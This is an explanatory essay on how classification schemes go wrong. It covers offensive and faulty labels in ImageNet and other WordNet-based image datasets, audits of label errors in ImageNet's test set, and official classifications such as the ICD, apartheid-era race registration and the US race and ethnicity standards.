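Other image collections were also built on WordNet, and *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) uses the term "WordNet effect" for the way they inherit its faults. Tiny Images, one such collection, had 79 million pictures sorted under about 76,000 nouns. Nobody had audited it before Prabhu and Birhane, who found racist slurs among its labels. In Tencent ML-Images, a collection from the Chinese technology company, they found at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the Princeton students had flagged, including "bad person",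 "orphan" and "mamma's boy".

According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, Prabhu and Birhane had suggested that the makers of Tiny Images review their labels for people, as ImageNet's team had. The makers withdrew the whole collection instead. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that "relied on nouns from WordNet". They added that there were too many pictures to check by hand, and that people could hardly recognize what was in them at 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger pictures and fewer categories, so its team could review the labels instead of withdrawing the whole dataset.

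Prabhu and Birhane also audited the pictures in ImageNet's 1,000-category competition set, which the team's review of the person subtree had left unchanged. Software detected people in 83,436 of the pictures. The researchers checked the most likely categories by hand and found 62 pictures they classed as misogynistic, including pornography, voyeuristic beach photographs and pictures taken up women's skirts. These were in clothing categories with unobjectionable names, such as "bikini", "miniskirt" and "brassiere", so reviewing the vocabulary for people would not have uncovered them.

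Newer collections often take their labels from web pages instead of WordNet, but matching words to people is still difficult. *Towards Fairer Datasets* showed that pictures were only loosely connected to their category names, and *Multimodal datasets* (2021) links this to criticism of alt-text, the descriptions that accompany images on web pages.

### What survived, and who uses it

Five years after *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face examined the cleaned release and found that several of its 158 categories of people still made little sense as labels for pictures. "Friend", "stranger" and "acquaintance" describe a relation between two people, which a picture of one person cannot show. Other categories overlap, such as "professor" and "assistant professor". "President" and "ex-president" depend on the date, and the presidents in the collection, all American,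 have since left office.

They also found disturbing pictures under innocuous names. "Sleeper" includes people asleep on trains and in bed who did not know that anyone was photographing them, and "model" consists largely of sexualised pictures of women. These categories passed the first test because the 12 students judged only whether names and definitions were offensive. Luccioni and Crawford mistakenly write that the students judged the images.

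Deleting a category did not always delete its pictures, because many pictures in ImageNet had more than one label. Luccioni and Crawford traced 25,593 pictures, roughly one in forty of those in the deleted categories, that stayed in the collection under another label. Some of the changes are harmless, as when a "songstress" remains as a "singer". But pictures from "cover girl" remain under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" under "bosom", so the people in them are now labeled as a garment or a body part.

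The larger problem was that hardly anyone had switched to the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular public library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one used the 2021 release, although 20 were newer than it. Another 24 used the 2011 release, which ImageNet's website no longer offered, and 38 used copies kept by Google or Microsoft that still had the old categories. The remaining two used a reduced version other researchers had made to speed up training. ImageNet's makers had no way to recall these other copies.

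More recent papers point both ways:

- *Cleaned version.* The researchers behind *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) trained on the 2021 release. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) lists 13.15 million ImageNet pictures, which matches its size.
- *Old version.* *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reports 21,843 labels, the number in Google's copy. *VISReg* (2026) gives 14.2 million pictures, the size of the 2011 release. So does a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

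Some researchers have moved to the cleaned version, but the old one was still in use in 2026. A handful of papers is too few to show which is more common.

A model trained on the old version will not necessarily call anyone a loser. The 1,000-category set is still the standard collection for training and testing image models, as *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) notes. According to *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers mostly use the full collection for a first round of training and then test the model on other tasks. In the 2025 paper on attention heads, for example, the researchers replaced the model's list of possible answers with the 1,000 competition categories before the second round. The textbook's method trains the model on the pictures alone, without labels. When a model does train on the labels, the old categories may still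 shape its representations, because it has to learn to separate "losers" from other people. The audits did not measure how much of this effect remains afterwards.

### Bad words or a bad idea?

Yang and colleagues describe WordNet's vocabulary as "stagnant", and a word list from the 1980s and 1990s will contain terms that people now find unacceptable. Judging by the team's own figures, though, updating the list would solve only part of the problem. Of the 2,674 categories that the team removed, only 438, about one in six, had names that the students found offensive in every context. The rest were sensitive or hard to picture. An updated list would still include "Christian" and "epidemiologist", because the words themselves are acceptable. The problem is applying them to a stranger based on a photograph, which is what Crawford and Paglen had objected to.

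In their announcement, Yang and colleagues say that "safe" describes only a category's name, and does not mean that anyone can or should infer the label from a picture. They want people to make that judgment case by case, and give the example of a system that identifies swimmers to protect them.

The swimmers are a good answer to the critics' most sweeping claims. Luccioni and Crawford call the practice "automated essentialism", meaning that it treats identity as something fixed that a machine can see. That fairly describes a system that picks out debtors or kleptomaniacs. But picking out swimmers at a pool requires no judgment about anyone's identity, because a camera only has to detect that a person is in the water and swimming. The camera's makers have not made the physiognomist's mistake of inferring character from appearance, though they may still owe the swimmers an explanation of what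 happens to the footage.

Some of the categories the critics attack could be repaired in the same way. Luccioni and Crawford ask why someone hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman". "Person hanging up laundry" would describe the same picture without guessing at an occupation. Yang and colleagues similarly wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". These changes go further than deleting words, because they replace a kind of person with an activity the picture shows. They would not help with "stranger" or "philanthropist", which have no visible activity to substitute.

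The critics can reply that the team's tests were bound to miss this distinction. Neither test measured whether someone could tell from the picture alone that the label was true. The imageability rating may favour stereotypes, because a strong stereotype makes a category easy to picture. Yang and colleagues concede that "bridegroom" got its perfect score from imagery that was "highly culturally-biased". More raters would not have corrected this, since they would have been answering the same question. Showing people the pictures and asking what they could tell from them would have been a more suitable test for an image collection.

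Even so, the case for deleting the worst categories does not depend on settling the dispute. Someone who thinks all such labelling is wrong still has reason to prefer 158 categories to 2,832, particularly while models are still being trained on the old ones. Prabhu and Birhane "strongly advocate" removing offensive categories, but warn that a quick fix can hide a problem and make people think it has been solved. In the reply that Ruiz quotes, Crawford and Paglen similarly doubted that "technical de-biasing" would be enough but applauded the team for "taking the first step". The danger Prabhu and Birhane describe is real if researchers take "safe" to mean that a label is accurate, a reading the team had expressly rejected.

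Repairing the categories also doesn't settle who has the authority to decide how a person is categorized. The people in ImageNet's photographs had no say in their labels. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose makers paid the participants, obtained their consent and asked them to state their age and gender. For facts like these, a person's own answer is better evidence than a stranger's guess from a photograph, but it is much more expensive to collect. Prabhu and Birhane worry that paying for pictures would limit such datasets to institutions that can afford them and fill them mostly with people who need the money.

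## Are ImageNet's categories of objects and animals more reliable?

Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly audited ImageNet's 1,000-category competition set. They found its categories much sounder than ImageNet's categories of people, but faulty enough to distort the scores of the models tested on them. Because 997 of the 1,000 categories are not kinds of people, these audits help show whether the problems found in the categories of people are specific to people. One might expect them to be, since a label like "goldfinch" isn't offensive and whether a bird is a goldfinch has a definite answer.

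Most of the audits cover ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures, 50 for each category, that researchers use to score models. The audits found three kinds of fault, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of each. First, a picture can have the wrong label although the category is sound, like a school bus labelled "passenger car". Second, a picture can have several right labels although ImageNet allows only one. For example, ImageNet labels a picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp "monitor". Third, the category itself can be at fault, because it duplicates another or has no clear definition. ImageNet has one category for "sunglass" and another for "sunglasses", and the pictures in both show sunglasses.

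### The question the workers answered

ImageNet's workers had checked one proposed label at a time, without seeing the other categories. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, investigated what this did to the labels. They took 10,000 of the test pictures and collected judgements in two stages:

1. Ten image models each proposed their five likeliest labels for a picture. With ImageNet's own label, that made about 14 candidates. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged each candidate separately, as ImageNet's workers had.
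2. Other workers saw the most popular candidates for a picture side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

In the first stage, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the pictures. They often accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which people saw only one object. Workers who could compare the candidate labels chose far fewer. Much of the confusion therefore came from asking about each label separately, since someone who accepts "passenger car" for a school bus may well reject it when "school bus" is also an option.

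The search engine often determined an image's label. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and few people can tell them all apart. If a search for one breed returned a picture of another, the workers were unlikely to notice. The procedure was the same for terriers as for "Bahamian" or "hobbyist", so its weaknesses affected categories of animals as well as categories of people.

### One label for a crowded desk

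More than a fifth of the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues examined contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these 2,156 pictures, most workers chose a different main object from the one ImageNet had labelled. For pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, they tended to choose the military uniform.

Models often gave ImageNet's label even when other labels were also right. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would do this if it hadn't learned which label ImageNet tends to use. A model that picks at random among a picture's *k* right labels matches ImageNet's label with probability 1/*k*. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor and a keyboard, so such a model would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the best models of the day matched it 71% of the time.

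Tsipras and colleagues found that models beat chance at picking ImageNet's label even on pictures where people thought a different object was the main one. The models had partly learned which of several correct answers the makers' searches had happened to use, rather than simply naming the most prominent object, which would have been reasonable.

The usual remedy is to accept any correct label. When only ImageNet's own label counted as correct, models scored about 10 percentage points lower on pictures with several objects than on the rest. The gap nearly vanished when Tsipras and colleagues accepted a label for any object in the picture. But the choice of categories also contributes to the problem. For example, "car wheel" and "sports car" are both categories, and a photograph of a sports car usually shows its wheels.

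### Counting the wrong labels

Beyer and colleagues also relabelled the whole test set. They collected candidate labels from six models, kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it, and sent the remaining 24,889 pictures to human raters. Five raters judged each set of up to eight candidates, answering yes, no or maybe to each, and a statistical method gave more weight to the more reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163, which had no candidate labels left.

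ImageNet's original labels matched the new ones for 90.0% of the pictures, while the best single model, which was trained on the original labels, matched them for 90.6%. The new labels can still be wrong, because no person saw the pictures on which all six models made the same mistake as ImageNet. The raters also struggled to tell similar animals apart, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as an extra vote on every animal picture.

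Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ImageNet's labels with a program that compared each label with a model's predictions. The program flagged 5,440 pictures, and five Mechanical Turk workers checked each one. For 2,916 pictures, 5.8% of the test set, fewer than three workers chose ImageNet's label alone. A majority preferred the model's label for 1,428 of these pictures, accepted both labels for 597 and rejected both for 293. There was no majority for the remaining 598.

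Expert reviewers then checked a sample that included pictures the program had not flagged, and found faults in 16% of the unflagged ones. From this sample, the researchers estimated that nearly 20% of the test set has label errors. But in more than half of the faulty pictures the program had missed, the experts thought both labels were right. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures simply needed a different label. The 20% figure therefore includes pictures that show several things as well as mislabelled ones.

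Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 pictures with a clear correction. On those pictures, NASNet-Large, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels. That is plausible, but the test favoured ResNet-18 because a closely related model, ResNet-50, had proposed the corrected labels.

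### What wildlife experts found

Wild animals make up 269 of the 1,000 categories, and ImageNet's makers consulted no wildlife experts about them. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check these categories and all 13,450 of their test pictures. Two or three experts independently checked most groups of animals. For example, two postdoctoral researchers in primate biology and a zoo keeper checked the primates. When experts disagreed, the majority decided, and ties went in the label's favour.

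They found that 12.3% of the pictures did not show the animal named. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half the pictures were wrong. The mistakes followed patterns:

| Category | Pictures wrong | What the wrong pictures mostly showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
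| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles, sitting on leaves |

The black-footed ferret is endangered and active at night, so photographs of it are rare, while photographs of pet ferrets are common. The "kit" in "kit fox" is also the word for any young fox. Asking more members of the public would not have helped much, because people are likely to make these mistakes when they go by the names.

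The experts also judged that 11.9% of the categories overlapped with another and that 11.5% had no clear definition. A meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but the two are separate categories. Most elephants with long tusks are African elephants, yet "tusker" and "African elephant" are also separate. The competition's organisers had tried to prevent overlap by choosing categories so that none lay above another in WordNet's hierarchy, but this method could not exclude overlaps that WordNet did not record.

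Experts could not always settle what belonged in a category. One expert explained that some people call katydids "bush-crickets" and others do not count them as crickets at all. The expert wrote that calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect", because the answer depends on where someone sets the boundary.

The selection of animals heavily favoured the United States and Europe. Of the 25 bird species that have their own category, 60% live in the United States and 48% in Europe, regions that have only 8.4% and 5.0% of the world's bird species. There are about sixty species of eagle, but only the bald eagle, the American national bird, has a category. Mammals have 93 categories for about six thousand known species, while insects have 27 for a million.

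The same skew appears inside categories whose labels are all correct. Every test picture under "jay" shows a jay, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A model could score well on this category and still fail to recognise a green jay from Central America. This emphasis on familiar animals is a poor basis for claiming that a model has the concept of a jay, though it would suit a program for sorting American holiday photographs. Relabelling cannot correct the skew because the labels are already correct.

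### When the category is the problem

WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that ImageNet's pictures for this category include striped house cats, small South American wild cats and tigers. WordNet has a second "tiger cat" entry for the wild cats, and typing "tiger cat" into a search engine doesn't specify which meaning is intended. ImageNet also has a "tabby" category, whose definition overlaps with that of the striped "tiger cat". When Kisel and colleagues ran an image model on the training pictures labeled "tiger cat", it classified 57% as tabbies, 24% as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats.

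The pictures in the category "canoe" are even further from its definition. All the test pictures show kayaks, and ImageNet has no category for kayaks. Kisel and colleagues used a model that matches pictures to written names, and it got 48% of these pictures right when the category was named "canoe" and 100% when they changed the name to "kayak". Only the name had changed, so the low score had come from the name.

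Other categories have become duplicates because usage has changed. "Laptop" and "notebook" may once have meant different sizes of computer, but people now use the words interchangeably, so more careful labelling can't separate them. Kisel and colleagues list 151 categories with similar problems, in 48 groups. Not all 151 are necessarily defective, because the list includes things that merely tend to appear together, such as microphones and stages.

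Unclear categories also make it harder to count wrong labels. More than one earlier study had reviewed 57% of the test pictures, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set. Kisel and colleagues attribute this to the teams interpreting the categories differently. They hired an expert to relabel pictures of four related animals, and found that 44% of the "weasel" pictures were labeled correctly. That figure depends on a narrower definition of a weasel than WordNet's, which is so broad that it could cover the other three animals too.

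### The mistakes that remained

By 2022 the best models made few enough apparent mistakes for people to inspect them all. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 pictures for which earlier researchers had listed every acceptable label they could find. The model gave 676 answers that were not on the lists. A panel of five people reviewed them and discussed any new answer on which they disagreed. In one case the model had answered "bagel" for a picture of unbaked bagels labelled "dough".

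The panel reviewed only the 676 answers already marked wrong, and decided that 298 of them were correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. That raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, but the panel had little chance of finding answers wrongly marked correct. It also settled doubtful category boundaries by looking at ImageNet's own pictures instead of the dictionary definition. This is fair to a model trained on similar pictures, but it makes ImageNet's pictures the definition of the concept.

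The other 378 answers were real mistakes, and the panel rated about 41% of them as obvious to anyone who understood the categories. One was "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. Faults in the answer key therefore account for only some of the answers marked wrong. In 14% of the real mistakes, the pictured object had no ImageNet category, and the model named something similar. For example, the model called a chinchilla a hamster when "chinchilla" was not an available answer.

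### How much better labelling can fix

The most recent full audit is from August 2026. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 test pictures from scratch. The annotators first studied the pictures in each category and rewrote its definition where necessary. WordNet's "ear, spike", for instance, means an ear of grain, but most of the pictures show corn. They then marked each object that a viewer would readily notice, with suggestions from AI models and reference photographs of wildlife to help them. Their counts make it possible to separate the faults by remedy:

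| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right label, and ImageNet has it | 28,685 | 57.4% | None needed |
| Several right labels, including ImageNet's | 15,279 | 30.6% | Accept several answers |
| One right label, but ImageNet has another | 2,763 | 5.5% | Change the label |
| Several right labels, but not ImageNet's | 1,387 | 2.8% | Change the label and accept several answers |
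| Nothing from any of the 1,000 categories | 1,886 | 3.8% | Add a category or drop the picture |

The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, about 12% of the test set. Better labelling can correct 69% of them, because a suitable category already exists. The other 31% need a new category or a different picture. The most common fault, a correct but incomplete label, needs only a more generous scoring rule. But how common it is depends on how closely people look. Earlier relabelling projects found that several labels applied to 11% to 22% of pictures, while Volkov and colleagues found this in 33%.

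The table makes the categories look better than they are. The annotators treated pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook" as the same answer, so duplicates do not count as errors. They also preferred renaming a category to discarding its pictures, so some labels are correct only under a new definition. The annotators were not wildlife experts either, and Luccioni and Rolnick's figures imply that between 12% and 23% of the wild animal categories overlap or lack a clear definition, depending on how many do both. Luccioni and Rolnick concluded that removing the biases and inconsistencies would essentially mean replacing the structure of the whole dataset.

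The faulty labels lower some models' scores more than others'. The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model since superseded, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points. Volkov and colleagues infer that label quality matters more for models that rely less on this kind of training. A researcher using the original labels would therefore have underestimated GPT-5.4 more than EVA-02, partly because GPT-5.4 had not learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels.

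The errors also spread to tests built from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models often misclassify, and estimates that 36% to 44% of its labels are wrong. A good model will nearly always be marked wrong on a mislabelled picture, so researchers who collect models' failures end up with mislabelled pictures as well as difficult ones.

Those who call people a special case are right about the scale of the problem. ImageNet's makers removed 94% of the categories of people, and no audit of the competition set suggests removing nearly that share. But the comparison favours objects and animals, because the makers reviewed every category of people in the full collection, whereas these audits cover only the 1,000 categories that the organisers selected for a competition. None of the audits checked the roughly 18,000 other categories in the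 full collection that don't describe people.

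## How do official classifications get made, and what do they leave out?

A small group at Princeton wrote WordNet's categories, and ImageNet's makers adopted them without consulting wildlife experts or the people in the photographs. Governments and international bodies usually make classifications more formally, through committees and public consultations, and the results sometimes have the force of law. In *Sorting Things Out*, a sociological study, Bowker and Star (1999) examined how people make and use such official schemes. They found faults like those in ImageNet, including overlapping categories and cases with no proper place, but did not attribute them to carelessness.

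Bowker and Star define a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal)" that people put things into so that they can do some kind of work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, have categories that never overlap, and include a place for everything in its field. Bowker and Star had not found a working system that met these requirements, and they doubted that any could. Librarians, for instance, number their books by subject but may put bestsellers on a separate shelf and lock up the rare ones.

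### Why working classifications go unnoticed

Bowker and Star treat classifications as infrastructure, like wiring or plumbing. People rely on them for other work and stop noticing them until something goes wrong. A library reader, for example, may think about catalogue numbers only when a book is on the wrong shelf.

Once a hospital's forms, software and bills use the same list of diseases, its staff can do their jobs without knowing who wrote the list or what the alternatives were. Changing the list means changing everything that depends on it, so a choice its makers once argued about can come to look like a fact. The reasons for the choice may also be hard to recover. Bowker and Star write that the decisions behind most nineteenth-century standards are "forever lost to the historical record".

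Wide use of a classification scheme is weak evidence that people believe in it. Bowker and Star cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the terms of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, with one another and with their accounting departments, although they often don't believe in the categories. A diagnosis that appears in thousands of patient records may look widely endorsed, even though some of the psychiatrists only needed a term that the accounts office would accept.

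### The people and things left over

A residual category is a catch-all class, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", for cases that a scheme's other classes don't cover. One of the two sociologists found seven residual categories on a single computer, including folders named "misc." and "remember to look up".

Star traced her interest in them to her childhood in Rhode Island, where children greeted a newcomer by asking "what are you?" Most could answer with some mixture of Italian, French and Portuguese. Star's answer was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, and some children asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

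A residual category such as "other" gives every case a place in a scheme, but its members may have nothing in common except that the makers did not provide for them. It is a poor test of a model's concepts, because there may be no shared feature for the model to learn. Its contents also depend on the rest of the list, so adding a new category can move things out of "other" although nothing about them has changed. The size of the residual category is still useful, because a scheme that puts a large share of cases there probably fits them badly.

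### How diseases got their codes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the list governments use to record what people die of. It originated in the nineteenth century, when faster travel spread epidemics across borders. Ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca had to wait in quarantine until any infected passenger would have shown symptoms. The delay cost shipowners money, and a black market in clean bills of health soon appeared. Governments wanted to know who was dying of what and where, and they needed a common list to compare their figures.

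Statisticians took the lead in writing the International Classification of Diseases. Jacques Bertillon, who ran the statistical office of the city of Paris, drew up the list that the International Statistical Institute adopted in 1893. In 1900 the French government called the first international conference to revise it, and revisions followed about every ten years. The World Health Organization took over the work after the Second World War. Bowker and Star studied the tenth edition, and the eleventh took effect in 2022.

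The people who used the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) wanted different things from it. Statisticians needed categories with enough cases to count, so the ICD, whose full title calls it a "statistical" classification, leaves out diseases too rare to matter statistically. Doctors disagreed about what some diseases were, with one specialty regarding cancer as a local growth to cut out and another as a disorder of the whole immune system. Other categories recorded a judgement about blame. According to Bowker and Star, by 1930 the international rules treated death from starvation as a misfortune for an adult but as homicide for a child, although the physical effects are much the same.

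The resulting list classifies diseases by at least four overlapping principles. For example, it groups some diseases by the part of the body they affect and others by their cause, so an infected heart valve could reasonably go under the heart or under infections. Coders need a rule to choose between them. The rule keeps the figures consistent, but it isn't evidence that the infection is really one kind of disease and not the other.

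Older lists can be hard to interpret. Bowker and Star quote a table of deaths for 1650 that includes 696 people who died of being "aged", 9 who died of grief and 31 killed by wolves. Those 31 more likely died of an illness, since wolves had probably died out in England well before 1650 and "wolf" was also a name for an ulcerous disease. Bowker and Star take the wolves literally, and remark that by 1948 the ICD no longer had a category for such deaths.

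### Cooperating without agreeing

Bowker and Star use the idea of a boundary object, which Star developed with James Griesemer in 1989, to explain how so many groups could share one list. A boundary object is something that several communities use in their own ways but all recognise as the same thing. It is loosely structured in common use and more strictly structured within each community.

Star and Griesemer studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors. Both groups used maps of California with the same outline. The collectors' maps emphasised trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones. The two groups could cooperate in recording where an animal came from without agreeing on what mattered about the place.

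Specialists had several rival schemes for dividing non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, a group of blood cancers. The tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) took its categories for these cancers from the Working Formulation, an attempt to find common ground among the schemes, and listed the rival schemes' terms in an alphabetical index. A doctor who used one of those schemes could look up a familiar term and find its code, although the ICD's editors warned that the match was not always exact. Doctors who divided lymphomas differently could therefore contribute to the same national count, but the count lost some of the distinctions they disagreed about.

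A boundary object is an awkward reference taxonomy because it is a compromise that may not match any specialist's own concepts. Some medical datasets use the shared codes as labels, and a model that reproduces those codes has learned the compromise.

### Race classification under apartheid

South Africa's National Party came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, a system of racial separation that required officials to assign every person to a race. Under the Population Registration Act of 1950, the four main groups were Europeans, Asiatics, "coloureds" (people of mixed race) and "natives", whom the government also called Bantu. The Group Areas Act, passed the same year, used these groups to decide where people could live and work.

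Officials began classifying people from their answers on the 1951 census forms. The census director could change a person's group after giving that person notice and a chance to be heard. Anyone who objected to a classification had thirty days to appeal to a local board, and could then go to the courts. The average wait was fourteen months.

The boards went by appearance and by "general acceptance", meaning the race other people took a person to be. They did not at first use ancestry, presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable black African ancestry. To judge appearance, officials examined hair, cheekbones and skin, and felt people's earlobes because of a belief that black people's were softer. In the "pencil test", an official put a pencil in a person's hair. If it stayed in place when the person bent down, officials judged the hair too thick to be a coloured person's.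 To judge acceptance, they took statements from employers, clergy and neighbours, and asked some people whether they slept on the floor or in a bed.

Bowker and Star argue that this procedure mixed two ideas of what a category is. An Aristotelian category has fixed conditions, which a thing either meets or doesn't. A prototypical category is built around a typical example and includes whatever is similar enough to it. The law required exact, exclusive groups, as in an Aristotelian category, but officials sorted people by their resemblance to a type. This gave officials great power over anyone in between, because they could use either the formal rule or their own impression, whichever suited them.

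In ten reported cases about the merits of a racial reclassification, judges upheld the board's decision only once. These cases do not give an error rate for the whole population, because they include only disputes that people thought worth taking to court. They do show that two official bodies applying the same law could assign the same person to different races.

About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. The changes recorded for 1968 were as follows:

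| Change of group | People reclassified | At their own request |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured to white | 91 | 91 |
| Bantu to coloured | 136 | 136 |
| White to coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 |

All 227 people who moved to a group with more rights had asked to move, but only 4 of the 38 who moved to a group with fewer rights had. Classification determined which schools, jobs and homes people could have, so applicants were doing more than correcting a description of themselves. One coloured trader asked officials to classify him as African so that he could keep his business in an African district, and they did.

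Bowker and Star use *torque* for the twisting of a person's life when an official category conflicts with the person's own history. In 1961, officials classified a Cape Town family as coloured. The eldest daughter had to postpone her marriage to a white man, and the second had to leave her white school. She studied by correspondence for eight years, because her parents feared that sending her to a coloured school would harm their case. The family eventually won their appeal after a stranger who had read about them in a newspaper lent them the money to pursue it.

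The laws could also conflict. Under one act, a child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, then at sixteen receive an identity card under the other act that classified the child as African, and have to leave home. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson, the son of a coloured man and a white woman, changed groups repeatedly as he married and moved house. At fifty he received his fifth classification, which finally allowed him to live legally with his wife and children.

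### When people respond to their category

Some South Africans changed how they lived to fit a category. Coloured families in Cape Town who wanted to pass as white switched from Afrikaans to English and made new friends. Their darker relatives became known as "window lookers", because they studied shop windows to avoid greeting them in the street.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a further step, in which people's responses change the category itself. He called this the looping effect. Experts define a kind of person, and people who learn they belong to it begin to think and act differently. The description then no longer fits, so the experts revise it, and people respond to the new one.

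Hacking's main example was multiple personality. A few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, after some sensational cases, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. According to Hacking's essay "Making Up People" (2006), the first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to look for many personalities as part of the diagnosis.

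People can also respond by contesting the category. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian activists lobbied it.

A label for a kind of person may be accurate when an expert assigns it and become inaccurate later, partly because people behave differently once they are labelled. Goldfinches don't behave differently when ornithologists reclassify them, so a mistaken bird label stays mistaken in the same way until someone corrects it.

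But a change in the figures does not prove that people have changed. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the number of Americans recorded as belonging to two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. The same caution applies to Hacking's example, since psychiatrists who start looking for a condition may also find cases they used to miss.

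### The US standards on race and ethnicity

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, decides which racial and ethnic categories US federal agencies must use. It issued its first standard in 1977, largely because the government needed consistent data to enforce new civil rights laws. The categories therefore had nearly the opposite purpose from South Africa's, although both governments had to divide a population into a few groups.

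OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two, leaving a minimum of five racial categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and White. A separate question asked whether a person was Hispanic or Latino, which the government treated as an ethnicity that people of any race could have. The standard also let people choose more than one race. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over this, while many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it for fear of losing distinctions that mattered for policy.

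The two-question format did not suit many Latinos. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or ended up only in "Some Other Race", the census's residual category. OMB (2024) treated this as one of the main signs that its options no longer matched how people preferred to identify. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) explains that the imprecise data also made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce.

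In March 2024, OMB replaced its separate questions on race and ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and told people to select all the answers that apply. "Hispanic or Latino" became one of seven equal categories. OMB also added "Middle Eastern or North African" for people whom the 1997 standard had classified as white. It described all seven categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and said they were not an attempt to define race biologically.

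Staff from 35 federal bodies worked on the revision, and the public sent in more than 20,000 comments. The staff also had evidence from a 2015 Census Bureau experiment, which tested different questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes and reinterviewed about 75,000 respondents to learn how they preferred to identify. Combining the race and ethnicity questions greatly reduced the number of Latinos who chose "Some Other Race".

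The experiment also helped OMB decide who belonged in the new category. Several commenters wanted Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese listed in it, but most participants from those groups had not chosen "Middle Eastern or North African" when given the option, so OMB left those groups out of its examples.

Critics also feared that many people who are both Black and Latino would now tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The experiment found no significant fall in their numbers. In separate interviews, however, about half of the participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had chosen both categories when they signed up. OMB adopted the single question anyway and promised more research.

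The 2024 standard remains in force but has not yet had most of its effects. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" but extended the final deadline for agencies to September 2029. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that the Trump administration might not use the new categories. In March 2026, OMB (2026) postponed the agencies' plans for adopting them by another year, to March 2027. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but in May the Census Bureau halted plans for a 2027 revision of its largest survey, the American Community Survey.

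In September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed that the 2030 census not ask about race or ethnicity. It would be the first census without such a question since the count began in 1790. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), describes race as one of the "immaterial personal characteristics" that should not distort the count. The bureau also expects more people to return a shorter form. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), the public had filed nearly 150,000 comments on the whole rule by the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

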